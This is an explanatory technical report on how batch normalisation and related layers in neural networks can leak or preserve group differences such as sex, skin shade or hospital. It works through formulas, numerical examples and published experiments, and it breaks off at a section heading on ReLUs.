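# Batch statistics and group membership: how normalisation layers leak or keep group differences in neural networks

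## What does batch normalisation do, and what counts as a leak of group membership?

Batch normalisation (BN) is a neural network layer that puts each feature on a common scale, using its mean and spread over the samples that the network processes together. Features are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, from an input such as a photograph or a brain scan. In image networks, features are grouped into channels, each of which holds the responses of one learned filter at every position in the picture. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced BN in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. With it, they matched the accuracy of an existing image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

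Most operations in a network process each sample separately. Wu and Johnson (2021) emphasise in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* that BN is the exception, because its output for one sample also depends on the other samples in the batch. When the samples come from people, a batch contains some mix of women and men, lighter and darker skin, or scans from different hospitals, and the batch mean and variance change with that mix.

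### The calculation for one channel

Take a single channel and the $m$ values that it has across a batch. BN computes

$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)^2,\qquad \hat{x}_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y_i=\gamma\hat{x}_i+\beta .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ separately for each channel, and with suitable values they can undo the standardisation altogether.

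Suppose four samples have the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10. The deviations from the mean are −7, −1, 1 and 7, the variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25, and the standard deviation is 5. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the standardised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=1$, the layer outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

Replacing the last sample with one that has the value 5 lowers the mean to 7 and the variance to 10. The normalised value of the sample with the value 9 then rises from −0.2, slightly below average, to about +0.63, only because another sample in the batch changed.

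In an image network, each channel has a value at every position, so $m$ counts positions as well as samples. For a batch of 32 images with a 14 × 14 map per channel, each channel's mean is taken over 6,272 values.

### Running statistics at inference

A trained network often has to judge one sample at a time, and its answer for a patient should not depend on who else is in the queue. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore replaced the batch values at inference, the stage at which a finished network makes predictions, with estimates for the whole training population. Their procedure passes many training batches through the finished network and averages the results. Most software takes a cheaper route and updates a stored average at every training step:

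$$\mu_{\text{run}}\leftarrow\lambda\,\mu_{\text{run}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mu ,$$

with the same rule for the variance. If the stored mean is 8, the current batch mean is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the new stored mean is 8.2. These stored averages are the running statistics. With a stored mean of 8 and a stored variance of 16, a sample with the value 9 always comes out at 0.25, whatever accompanies it.

The stored averages can be poor estimates because they include values from earlier steps, when the network had different weights. Wu and Johnson found that the averages lagged behind the current batch means, especially early in training. Recomputing the statistics on 1,000 to 10,000 images with the weights fixed gave stable results.

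Once the statistics are constants, BN is only a multiplication and an addition, so engineers usually merge it into the preceding layer. Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, give the formula for a convolution with weights $W$:

$$W'=\frac{\gamma W}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad b'=\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} .$$

The merged network computes the same outputs, but it no longer has a separate mean and variance to recalculate for a new population. Recalculating them recovered 20.1 percentage points of accuracy on corrupted test images before the merger, but the same procedure recovered nothing afterwards.

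### The normalisation batch and the weight-update batch

"Batch size" can mean the number of samples used for each weight update, or the number over which BN computes each mean and variance. Wu and Johnson call the second the normalisation batch size. In one of their training runs, each weight update used 8,192 images spread over 256 GPUs, while BN computed its mean and variance separately for the 32 images on each GPU.

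Gradient accumulation further increases the difference between the weight-update batch size and the normalisation batch size. In this common memory-saving method, the network processes several small batches in turn, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to change the weights), and only then updates the weights. Four passes of eight images give a weight-update batch of 32, but BN still normalises eight images at a time. If a researcher reports a batch size of 32 for such a run, that is the weight-update batch size, and anyone interested in BN needs to know that the normalisation batch size is eight. Synchronised BN enlarges the normalisation batch by sharing means and variances across processors, while "ghost" BN shrinks it by splitting the batch into parts and normalising each separately.

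### Group normalisation

Small normalisation batches give noisy statistics, and this was the problem that Wu and He set out to solve in *Group Normalization* (2018). Group normalisation (GN) takes its mean and variance from one sample only. It divides the $C$ channels of a layer into $G$ channel groups, 32 by default, and for sample $n$ and channel group $g$ on a map of height $H$ and width $W$ it computes

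$$\mu_{n,g}=\frac{1}{(C/G)HW}\sum_{c\in g}\sum_{h,w}x_{n,c,h,w},\qquad \sigma^2_{n,g}=\frac{1}{(C/G)HW}\sum_{c\in g}\sum_{h,w}\left(x_{n,c,h,w}-\mu_{n,g}\right)^2 .$$

The layer then standardises the values and applies a learned scale and shift, as in BN. With the default setting, a layer with 64 channels has groups of two channels each.

The "groups" in group normalisation (GN) are sets of channels, not groups of people, and GN receives no information about anyone's sex, skin shade or hospital. If 3, 9, 11 and 17 were the four values in one channel group of one image, GN would turn them into the same −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, whatever other images were in the batch.

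On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Wu and He measured an error of 34.7% for batch normalisation (BN) and 24.1% for group normalisation (GN) with two images per processor. With 32 images per processor, BN had a slightly lower error than GN, at 23.6% against 24.1%.

Two relatives complete the family. Layer normalisation treats all the channels of a sample as one channel group, and instance normalisation gives every channel a group of its own. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) sets out the same four definitions, which differ only in the values that share a mean:

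| Layer | Values that share one mean and variance | Do other samples affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | one channel, all positions, all samples in the normalisation batch | in training yes, at inference no |
| Layer normalisation | all channels and positions of one sample | no |
| Instance normalisation | one channel, all positions of one sample | no |
| Group normalisation | one channel group, all positions of one sample | no |

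### Where batch normalisation is still in use

BN remains common in convolutional networks, especially where speed or power is limited. In *YOLOv12*, Tian, Ye and Doermann (2025) built a real-time object detector around attention, the core operation of transformers, but used convolutions with BN instead of the usual linear layers with layer normalisation because they run more efficiently. Rehan and colleagues worked with networks for microcontrollers, and *ShiftQAT* (2026) concerns an image accelerator with no normalisation stage, so BN must be folded into the weights before deployment. Outside ordinary photographs, the hearing-aid network in *SpikeAid* (2026) uses fixed BN statistics, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) includes BN in the convolutional design it adopts for neutrino images.

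Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, mostly normalise each sample, or each token (a word or piece of a word), separately. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, which divides a token's features by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. Classical vision transformers still use layer normalisation, and the U-Nets in many image generators still use group normalisation.

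One reason for the preference is that sentences differ in length, and a layer that handles every token separately can process them without difficulty, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains. Layer normalisation also works identically in training and at inference, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). BN does not, and the mismatch harms performance in transformers. Experiments in *PowerNorm* (2020) showed that batch statistics strayed much further from the running statistics in a transformer than in a convolutional network, where the distance was close to zero. *Understanding the Failure of Batch Normalization for Transformers in NLP* (2022) also links large deviations of this kind to poor performance. Leaks between samples are therefore mainly a concern for convolutional networks, which are still widely used for medical scans and faces.

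### Groups, metadata and confounders

In this report, a group is a category of people or of data sources, such as a sex, a range of skin shades or a hospital. Group membership is one kind of metadata, which *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines as variables that describe the training samples but are not input to the model. Metadata can also be continuous, like age.

A metadata variable is a confounder when it affects the input and is also associated with the label the network has to predict. Lu and colleagues encountered one when they pooled brain scans from three sources to diagnose HIV infection and mild cognitive impairment. Scanners and protocols differ between sites and leave traces in the images. One source had contributed people with cognitive impairment and healthy controls, but nobody with HIV. A network could therefore lower its training error by recognising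 where a scan came from, without finding any sign of disease.

Suppose a network classifies photographs of faces as female or male. Skin shade affects the pixels, and it is a confounder if it also correlates with the label in the training photographs. For example, if 70% of the women but only 40% of the men have lighter skin, the network can use light skin as evidence for "female", which makes it more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women.

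*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) defines a confounder more strictly, as a variable that influences both the input and the label. Its example is age in the diagnosis of neurodegenerative disease from brain scans. Age and diagnosis may be linked because the disease speeds up ageing, or only because the study recruited patients who were older than the controls. For the problems discussed here, association with the label is enough, because a network can learn to exploit a correlation whatever its cause.

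### Two senses of "leak"

Wu and Johnson describe information leakage within a batch. A sample's prediction depends on the other samples through the batch mean and variance. If those samples carry a useful clue, the network may learn to rely on it, as happened in experiments with batches built to a fixed pattern. This information comes from outside the sample. In the four-number example, a value moved from −0.2 to +0.63 because a neighbour changed.

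Group membership can also persist in a sample's own features. A scan carries traces of its scanner before it is batched with other scans, and standardisation does not necessarily remove them. If the values 3 and 9 came from one hospital and 11 and 17 from another, the first hospital's values are still the two lowest after BN. Shah and colleagues note more generally that batch, layer, instance and group normalisation all standardise features without explicitly removing the effect of a confounder.

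This distinction determines which remedies can work. Neither GN nor running statistics addresses the information a sample carries about its own group. GN completely prevents samples from affecting each other's normalisation, but may leave all the information about the hospital in place. Running statistics prevent this only at inference, after the weights have been trained. If the network learned to rely on information from other samples in the batch, it loses that information at inference and becomes less accurate.

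### How to measure each kind

The direct test for information that arrives through the batch is to hold a sample fixed, change the other samples in its batch and record how the output changes. Comparing a network's accuracy under batch statistics with its accuracy under running statistics is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. Wu and Johnson lowered the error of a network trained with normalisation batches of two by about 6.5 percentage points by using batch statistics in the test, although the other images in each batch were random and carried no useful information. The gain came from matching the training conditions. A convincing test for a leak therefore keeps the size of the normalisation batch constant and varies only its composition.

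Researchers commonly test for group information in a sample's own features with a second, usually small, classifier. They freeze the network, extract features, train the classifier to predict the group from them, and score it on samples it was not trained on. The score needs the right baseline. If 800 of 1,000 scans come from hospital A, a classifier that always answers "A" is right 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, is only 50%. A classifier that recognises 90% of the scans from A and 70% of those from B has an ordinary accuracy of 86% and a balanced accuracy of 80%. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a more flexible classifier might still succeed. Shah and colleagues review training methods that build such a classifier into training and penalise the network when its features stay correlated with the confounder.

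Lu and colleagues relied on the squared distance correlation, dcor², which needs no second classifier. For every pair of samples $j$ and $k$, let $a_{jk}$ be the distance between their features and $b_{jk}$ the distance between their metadata values. From each entry in the table of $a_{jk}$, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table, which gives $A_{jk}$. The same steps turn $b_{jk}$ into $B_{jk}$. Then

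$$\mathrm{dcor}^2=\frac{\sum_{j,k}A_{jk}B_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}A_{jk}^2\;\sum_{j,k}B_{jk}^2}} .$$

dcor² is high when samples that are far apart in metadata are also far apart in features. For a whole population, it is zero only if metadata and features are independent. It detects relations that ordinary correlation misses. For example, if a metadata variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a feature equals its square, the ordinary correlation is zero, while dcor² is about 0.32. In small samples, the standard estimate tends to be above zero even for independent variables, so values from datasets of very different sizes are not directly comparable.

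Both tools can mislead when group and label are correlated. If HIV is more common among one hospital's patients than another's, features that are good for diagnosing it will partly predict the hospital, even if the network has learned nothing about scanners. Lu and colleagues dealt with this in their face and synthetic data by computing dcor² within each class, for instance among women and men separately, and averaging the results.

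A classifier or a dcor² value can show that the features contain group information, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Accuracy can show that it does if we know the best score possible without that information. Lu and colleagues generated artificial images on which a model that ignores the metadata has an expected accuracy of at most 83.3%, so a network that scores well above this must be using the metadata. For real scans and photographs, this maximum is unknown.

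## How can the batch mean and variance tell a network which group a sample belongs to?

Suppose that a channel's values average 0 in group A and 2 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. In a large batch with a share $p$ of samples from group B, the batch mean is $2p$ and the variance is $1+4p(1-p)$. The 1 comes from differences within the groups, and the rest comes from the difference between them. BN therefore turns an input $x$ into

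$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-2p}{\sqrt{1+4p(1-p)}} .$$

The output for an input of 1 depends heavily on the batch composition:

| Share of group B in the batch | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.32 | −0.38 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The value 1 is halfway between the two group means, so it gives no information about a sample's group if the groups are equally common and their values follow bell curves of the same width. The outputs for this value range from 1 to −1 entirely because of the other samples in the batch.

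The gradients depend on the other samples too, because they also pass through the batch mean and variance, as *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) points out. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, derive this effect exactly. If $\rho_j$ is the error signal that arrives at the output for sample $j$, BN passes back a signal proportional to

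$$\rho_j-\bar{\rho}-\hat{x}_j\,\overline{\rho\hat{x}} ,$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Take the earlier batch of 3, 9, 11 and 17, with standardised values of −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Suppose the error signal is 1 for the last sample and 0 for the others. BN then passes back 0.24, −0.18, −0.32 and 0.26. If these were scans of four patients, the three that the network had already classified correctly would still shape the update that corrects its mistake about the fourth.

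### How a network can use a number that all samples share

All samples in a normalisation batch share one mean and one variance per channel, so these numbers cannot distinguish one sample from another on their own. They become useful when the network combines them with the features it detects in a sample.

A channel might output 1 when a scan has a hospital's stamp in the corner and 0 when it does not. In a batch of four, the normalised value for an unstamped scan depends on how many of the other three have the stamp. It is 0 if none do, −0.58 if one does, −1 if two do and −1.73 if all three do. Later layers therefore receive the number of stamped scans in encoded form, even though the channel's original output for the unstamped scan is 0 in every case.

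Now suppose half of hospital B's scans have the stamp, hospital A's never do, and each batch comes from a single hospital. An unstamped scan from B will usually have a negative value in this channel, while every scan from A has a value of 0. The network can then recognise most of B's unstamped scans, even if nothing in the pictures shows which hospital they came from.

Rivoir, Funke and Speidel (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning*, demonstrated the principle with a task that a network cannot solve if it processes each sample separately. Each batch held two samples, each with the value 0 or 1, and the network had to predict for each sample whether the other had the same value. A small network with BN learned to do this.

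If BN acts directly on the inputs, two different values (0 and 1) have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so they become −1 and 1. Two equal values both become 0, so an output of 0 means "equal". This signal disappears under running statistics. If half the pairs are equal, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 0.125, so every input becomes either −1.41 or 1.41. In the experiment, the network always answered "different" once it had to use running statistics.

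### Randomly drawn batches

In ordinary training, the software shuffles the training set at the start of each pass and cuts it into consecutive batches. If the draws are independent, the groups of the other samples have no bearing on the group $g_i$ of sample $i$:

$$P(g_i=\mathrm{B}\mid\text{groups of the other samples})=P(g_i=\mathrm{B}) .$$

The batch mean still varies, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{32}=0.25$ in batches of 32 from an even mix of A and B. As a result, an input of 1 is normalised to between about −0.18 and 0.18 in two-thirds of batches. However, any given shift up or down is as likely for an ambiguous sample from A as for one from B, so the network cannot learn anything about the group from the shift.

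Shuffling a finite training set creates a slight dependence between the group memberships of samples in the same batch, because each sample appears only once per pass. With 500 samples from each group, the chance that a sample comes from B is 50%. Even if the other 31 samples in its batch all came from A, the chance would rise only to 500/969, or 51.6%, which would barely help a network identify the sample's group.

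### Batches from a single group

The situation is very different when every batch comes entirely from A or entirely from B. This can happen if a program reads files hospital by hospital, or if each hospital trains on its own computers.

The mean is 0 in an all-A batch and 2 in an all-B batch. BN subtracts the batch mean, so an average sample from either group becomes 0 and the offset between the groups disappears. During training, the later layers receive features with the same mean and variance for both groups in every channel. Other differences can survive, as in the stamp example.

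The offset between A and B returns at inference. If all-A and all-B batches are equally common, the running mean settles near 1. The running variance also settles near 1, because each batch contains only within-group variation. An average sample from A therefore becomes −1 and one from B becomes +1, so the later layers receive a gap of two standard deviations that was absent during training.

The size of the gap depends on how the software pools the variances. Wu and Johnson used a formula that also counts the differences between batch means. In this example it gives a variance of 2 and a gap of 1.41, which is smaller, but the later layers still weren't trained on it. The order of the batches also affects the normalised values. If training ends with ten all-B batches in a row and $\lambda$ is 0.9, the running mean rises from 1 to 1.65. With the running variance still at 1, an average sample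 from A then becomes −1.65 and one from B becomes 0.35.

Wu and Johnson measured the effect of such a mismatch in RetinaNet, an object detector that applies the same layers to image features at five different scales. They normalised each scale separately in training but used one pooled set of running statistics at inference. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100, was 34.1. It was 39.1 when they used the same method in both phases, whether they normalised the scales separately or pooled them.

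Rivoir and colleagues studied surgical videos, which are closer to data about people. Their networks had to recognise the current phase of a gallbladder operation, and each video showed one operation. A network with BN was right 89.6% of the time when the 64 frames in a batch came from four clips of 16 frames, but only 59.7% of the time when they came from a single clip. A network with GN improved from 87.9% to 89.3%, because longer clips gave it more context. Plots showed that the features of the training and test data had diverged in the BN network but not in networks without BN.

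In federated learning, several institutions train one network without exchanging their data, so each batch normally comes from a single source. *Stratify* (2025) describes how mismatched batch statistics between participants can make updates unstable and reduce performance. To fix this, it uses a BN layer that adds up sums from all participants to compute the mean and variance of the combined batch.

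### Batches with a structured mix

Batches that contain both groups can also provide clues, if the groups of the other samples help to predict a given sample's group. Suppose that half of all batches are 75% B and the other half are 25% B, so the groups are equally common across the training set. A sample with the ambiguous value of 1 then has a 75% chance of coming from B in a B-heavy batch and a 25% chance in the other batches.

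For bell-shaped distributions, the best possible guess of a sample's group from its own value alone is right 84.1% of the time. A network that could also work out which kind of batch the sample was in would be right 87.3% of the time. The network has this advantage only during training.

Strict balancing can also reveal which group a sample belongs to. If every batch of four contains exactly two samples from A and two from B, then a sample batched with two from A and one from B must come from B. To use this, the network would have to compare the sample's value with the batch total. That is possible in a small batch if the groups differ strongly in some channel, but in a large batch one sample's contribution is too small to distinguish from the noise. Random batches that are balanced only on average do not have this problem.

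### Experiments with patterned batches, 2017 to 2021

In the classic experiment on structured batches, Ioffe (2017, *Batch Renormalization*) trained an image classifier on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each normalisation batch of 32 images contained two images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes. Test accuracy was 67%, compared with 78.3% after training on random batches.

Ioffe suspected that the network had learned to classify images in pairs. To check this, Ioffe built test batches the same way, with 25 classes and two images of each, and normalised them with their own statistics. Accuracy rose to 76.5%. Another variant split each training batch into two halves and put the partners in different halves, which brought accuracy on single images to 77.4%.

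The test with paired images replaced running statistics with batch statistics, which can help by itself, and also restored the pattern. To separate the two effects, Wu and Johnson repeated the experiment with another network, ResNet-50. It predicted well with batch statistics from paired images, but badly with running statistics or with batch statistics from random images. The pairing must therefore have mattered, since batch statistics alone were not enough.

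Ioffe's own remedy, batch renormalisation, corrects each standardised value so that it matches the value under running statistics:

$$\hat{x}_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}\,r+d,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_{\text{batch}}-\mu_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}} .$$

In the example with groups A and B, suppose the running mean is 1 and the running standard deviation is 1.41. In an all-B batch, normalisation turns an input of 1 into −1, and the correction then gives −1 × 0.71 + 0.71 = 0. In an all-A batch, the same input is still 1 after normalisation, and the correction gives 1 × 0.71 − 0.71 = 0. The output no longer depends on the batch, except through the slow drift of the running statistics and the limits that Ioffe set on $r$ and $d$ to keep training stable. With this correction, the network trained on paired images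 reached 78.5%, the same as with random batches.

Wu and Johnson found a similar problem in a widely used object detector, Mask R-CNN. Its second stage, the "head", examines hundreds of candidate regions in a photograph and decides what each contains. If each processor (GPU) handles one photograph, all the regions in a normalisation batch come from the same scene and have a lot in common. The results for several versions of the head were as follows, with box AP measuring how well the detector finds and outlines objects:

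| Normalisation in the head | Photographs per GPU in training | Statistics at inference | Box AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | 1 | running | 30.7 |
| BN | 1 | batch | 41.5 |
| BN | 2 | running | 40.1 |
| BN, regions shuffled between GPUs | 1 | running | 41.7 |
| Synchronised BN | any | running | 41.7 |
| None | 2 | none | 41.1 |

Shuffling sends each region to a random GPU, where the head processes it, and then returns the result to the right photograph. Like synchronised BN, it normalises regions from different photographs together, and each method raised the box AP from 30.7 to 41.7.

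Wu and Johnson attribute the low score to leaked information. Their explanation is plausible, but the detector results support it less strongly than the paired images do, because shuffling both removes clues about the scene and brings the batch statistics closer to the running statistics. Either change could account for some of the improvement.

### Contrastive learning and the BYOL dispute, 2019 to 2021

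Leaks caused particular trouble in contrastive learning, which trains networks on unlabelled images. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, a method that takes two random crops of the same photograph, called the query and the key. The network has to match the query with its key among many keys from other photographs. To do this well, it should have to learn to recognise what the photographs show.

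With ordinary batch normalisation (BN), the network learned a shortcut. Each GPU normalised its own part of the batch, so a query and its matching key were normalised alongside the same photographs. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the statistics acted as a "signature" of that part of the batch, which narrowed down the possible matches. Accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, while the features became less useful for classifying images.

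They solved this by shuffling the keys before distributing them to the GPUs and leaving the queries in place. The batch statistics for a query and its key then came from different sets of samples, which removed the shortcut. Wu and Johnson report that SimCLR and BYOL, two other methods for learning from unlabelled images, used synchronised BN to address the same issue.

Researchers then disagreed about the role of BN in BYOL, which trains a network to predict a second network's output for another view of the same image, without comparing different images. Both networks could satisfy this goal by giving the same output for every image, but in practice they do not. Some researchers proposed that BN prevented this collapse by letting information about other images into the calculation, which would explain why BYOL learned nothing without BN.

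Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) confirmed in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* that simply removing BN reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74.3% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Replacing BN with layer normalisation did not help either. But when they chose the initial scale of each channel carefully, BYOL reached 65.7% without using batch statistics in training. With GN and standardised weights it reached 73.9%, almost as high as with BN.

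BYOL therefore did not need batch statistics, and BN probably helped mainly by compensating for badly scaled initial weights. Some information may still have passed between images in the original version, but a collapse after removing BN is poor evidence of such a leak, because BN also stabilises training.

### Later tests, 2022 to 2025

The surgical videos showed a leak more directly. Rivoir and colleagues trained networks to predict the time until the surgeon used a certain instrument, up to five minutes ahead. The network was supposed to use only past frames, but a batch could include later frames from the same operation. As in the stamp example, if the instrument appeared in one of those later frames, the mean of the channels that detect it went up, and their normalised values in earlier frames went down.

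When the researchers used batch statistics at test time, the predictions improved as soon as a batch contained a later appearance of the instrument. With running statistics, the only fair choice for live surgery, the average error after training on single clips of 256 frames was 88 seconds for batch normalisation (BN) and 67 seconds for group normalisation (GN). Training on four such clips per batch reduced the BN error to 66.5 seconds. The predictions still improved under batch statistics, so the leak had weakened but not disappeared.

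In 2025, *Spooky Action at a Distance* tested whether networks can learn to send information through normalisation statistics. The networks had to state the position of each value in a sequence of 250 random numbers. The convolutions could reach at most 64 positions to either side, so a network without normalisation could not locate positions in the middle. A network with BN could locate most of them using batch statistics, but lost this ability completely with running statistics. It had learned to pass information about position through the mean and variance, despite interference from the three other sequences in the batch.

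A second experiment examined how information can reach one particular input when all inputs receive the same statistics. A network processed two sequences of 129 numbers separately, except that they shared one mean and variance per channel at each normalisation layer. The network had to tell which sequence was which, and it succeeded only if about half of the numbers in one sequence also appeared in the other. This common stretch apparently allowed the network to produce a signal in one sequence that it could recognise in the other. Photographs of two different people have no such common stretch, so the result does not directly apply to them.

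Batch composition can also matter after training, because some methods adapt a network to new conditions by using batch statistics at inference. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports tests on a mix of images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise. A standard batch of 64 mixed images gave poor estimates of the mean and variance. Larger batches helped, but accuracy remained below the average for adapting to each kind of corruption separately. If a hospital used such a method, one patient's result would again depend on which other patients were in the batch.

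### From image labels to groups of people

These experiments concern class labels, the identity of an image, positions in a sequence and events in a video, not demographic groups. A network could learn a person's sex, skin shade or hospital from the batch in the same way, but this is an inference. The arithmetic supports it, since BN applies the same calculation to a channel that responds to skin shade as to any other, but how often this happens in practice is unknown.

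For a network to learn to infer a sample's group from the batch mean and variance, at least two conditions must hold. The other samples in the batch must help to predict that sample's group, which they don't if batches are drawn at random. The group must also help to predict the label, because otherwise inferring it would not reduce the training loss.

Both conditions can occur together in collections of brain scans. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) compared the participants at different imaging sites in three such collections. In ADHD-200, the sites differed significantly in age, sex and the proportion of people with a diagnosis. A network trained on batches from one site at a time could therefore use clues about the site to predict the diagnosis. In ABIDE I, an autism research collection, the sites also differed in age and sex, but not significantly in the proportion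 of patients, so recognising the site would be less useful for predicting the diagnosis.

Shuffling is the most obvious precaution, provided it mixes the groups within each normalisation batch. Synchronised BN combines only the samples that the processors hold at that moment, so it helps if each processor has scans from a different hospital, but doesn't change the mix of hospitals in the batch if all the scans come from the same one.

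### What outsiders can learn

Batch statistics can also help outsiders to obtain private data. In federated learning, an attacker who intercepts a participant's gradients can try to reconstruct the images behind them. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that a leading attack assumed the attacker knew the private batch's means and variances. Without them, the attacker recovered small images in less detail and could not produce a recognisable version of a large one. Doan and colleagues found that networks with BN memorised unusual and mislabelled images more strongly than networks without it. This made them more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tries to find out whether a particular sample was in the training set. When 5% of the training images were outliers, a standard measure of the attack's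 success was at least 4% higher on average with BN. "Membership" here refers to the training set, not to sex, skin shade or hospital. Property inference is an attack that tries to find out the make-up of the training data, such as its proportion of women. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes it as usually a minor threat to individuals, because it reveals a fact about the whole dataset, but a greater one if a participant's data come from only one or a few people.

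## Why does normalising a mixed batch leave the difference between groups in place?

In each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the same number from every sample in the batch and divides the results by a second number, regardless of group. This moves the average of the whole batch to zero, but the groups keep their positions relative to each other. If batches are drawn at random, the other samples in a batch don't reveal a sample's group, but the sample's own features still can.

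### The gap and the spread shrink together

Suppose that a channel averages $\mu_A$ in group A and $\mu_A+D$ in group B, with a standard deviation of $s$ within each group, and that a share $p$ of the batch comes from B. The batch mean is $\mu_A+pD$. On average, samples from A are $pD$ below it and samples from B are $(1-p)D$ above it. The variance of the whole batch consists of the variance within the groups and the squared distances of the group means from the batch mean, weighted by group size:

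$$\sigma^2=s^2+(1-p)(pD)^2+p\big((1-p)D\big)^2=s^2+p(1-p)D^2 .$$

Ignoring $\epsilon$, BN turns the group means into $-pD/\sigma$ and $(1-p)D/\sigma$. The gap between them is $D/\sigma$, and the spread within each group is $s/\sigma$. The standardised gap is therefore

$$\frac{D/\sigma}{s/\sigma}=\frac{D}{s},$$

exactly as before. For two bell-shaped groups of equal width, the standardised gap alone determines how well a threshold can tell them apart, so BN makes this no harder.

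With $D=2$, $s=1$ and equally large groups, the batch variance is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. BN therefore moves the group means from 0 and 2 to −0.71 and 0.71, and reduces the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.71. The threshold halfway between the means moves from 1 to 0 but remains one within-group standard deviation from each mean, so it identifies the group correctly 84% of the time both before and after BN.

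The unstandardised gap shrank from 2 to 1.41, which could mislead anyone who compares only the normalised group means. With $D=10$, the gap after BN is only 1.96, and in an evenly mixed batch it can never exceed 2, however different the groups are. But the spread within each group also falls, to 0.20, so the standardised gap is still 10 and a threshold misclassifies fewer than one sample in a million.

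Groups can also differ in their spread. If A and B both average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 3, BN reduces these to 0.45 and 1.34 in an evenly mixed batch. B is still three times as wide as A, and a sample far from zero still probably comes from B.

Ioffe and Szegedy showed that normalised values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 if all samples in a batch come from the same distribution. Random draws from a mixed population meet this condition, but the mean and variance are then those of the whole mixture, not of each group.

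### Features centred on the majority

If group B makes up only 10% of the batch, with $D$ and $s$ as before, the variance is 1 + 0.09 × 4 = 1.36 and the standard deviation is 1.17. After normalisation, the majority's mean is −0.17 and the minority's is 1.54. The gap is still 2 within-group standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between the means still classifies 84% of each group correctly.

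The position of zero has changed, however. The minority's mean is now nine times as far from zero as the majority's. In general this ratio is $(1-p)/p$, so the smaller the minority, the closer zero comes to the average member of the majority:

| Share of group B | Mean of A after BN | Mean of B after BN | Spread within each group | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
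| 10% | −0.17 | 1.54 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 1.94 | 0.98 | 2 |

Running statistics keep the group means the same at inference. If a network trained with 10% of its samples from B is used at a clinic where half the patients belong to B, the group means are still −0.17 and 1.54, but the mean across all patients there is 0.69 instead of 0.

Research on "long-tailed" data, in which a few classes supply most of the images, describes the same problem. According to *Compound Batch Normalization for Long-tailed Image Classification* (Cheng, Fang and colleagues, 2022), frequent classes dominate both the batch statistics and the learned scale and shift, so BN corrects shifts in the dataset as a whole but does not account for those within rare classes. The classes in this research are objects rather than groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to any small part of a batch.

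*Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Bao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) treats each channel's values after BN as roughly bell-shaped, with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $\gamma$. In the 10% example, the majority's mean is $\beta-0.17\gamma$ and the minority's is $\beta+1.54\gamma$, so this description fits the majority much better.

They also examined a network that misclassified a fountain pen, a rare class, as an eraser, a frequent one. The network had features specific to fountain pens, but they were much weaker than those for erasers. Bao and colleagues attribute this to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which a network learns mostly from frequent classes. When they changed how the network learned these parameters, so that their sizes became more even across channels, accuracy on rare classes improved, which supports their explanation. The improvement also shows that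 a network can contain information about a small class and still make little use of it.

*Training Faster by Separating Modes of Variation in Batch-normalized Models* (2018) derives BN's formula from the assumption that the data form a single bell-shaped cluster. For a mixture of clusters, the same derivation gives several sets of statistics. Deecke, Murray and Bilen (2018), in *Mode Normalization*, tested this idea on a mixture of four image collections that included handwritten digits, clothes and photographs of objects. The test error was 26.9% with BN and 23.2% with two sets of statistics. A small extra component learned to assign images to the two sets, and its flexibility may explain part of the gain.

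### What a ReLU does to each group

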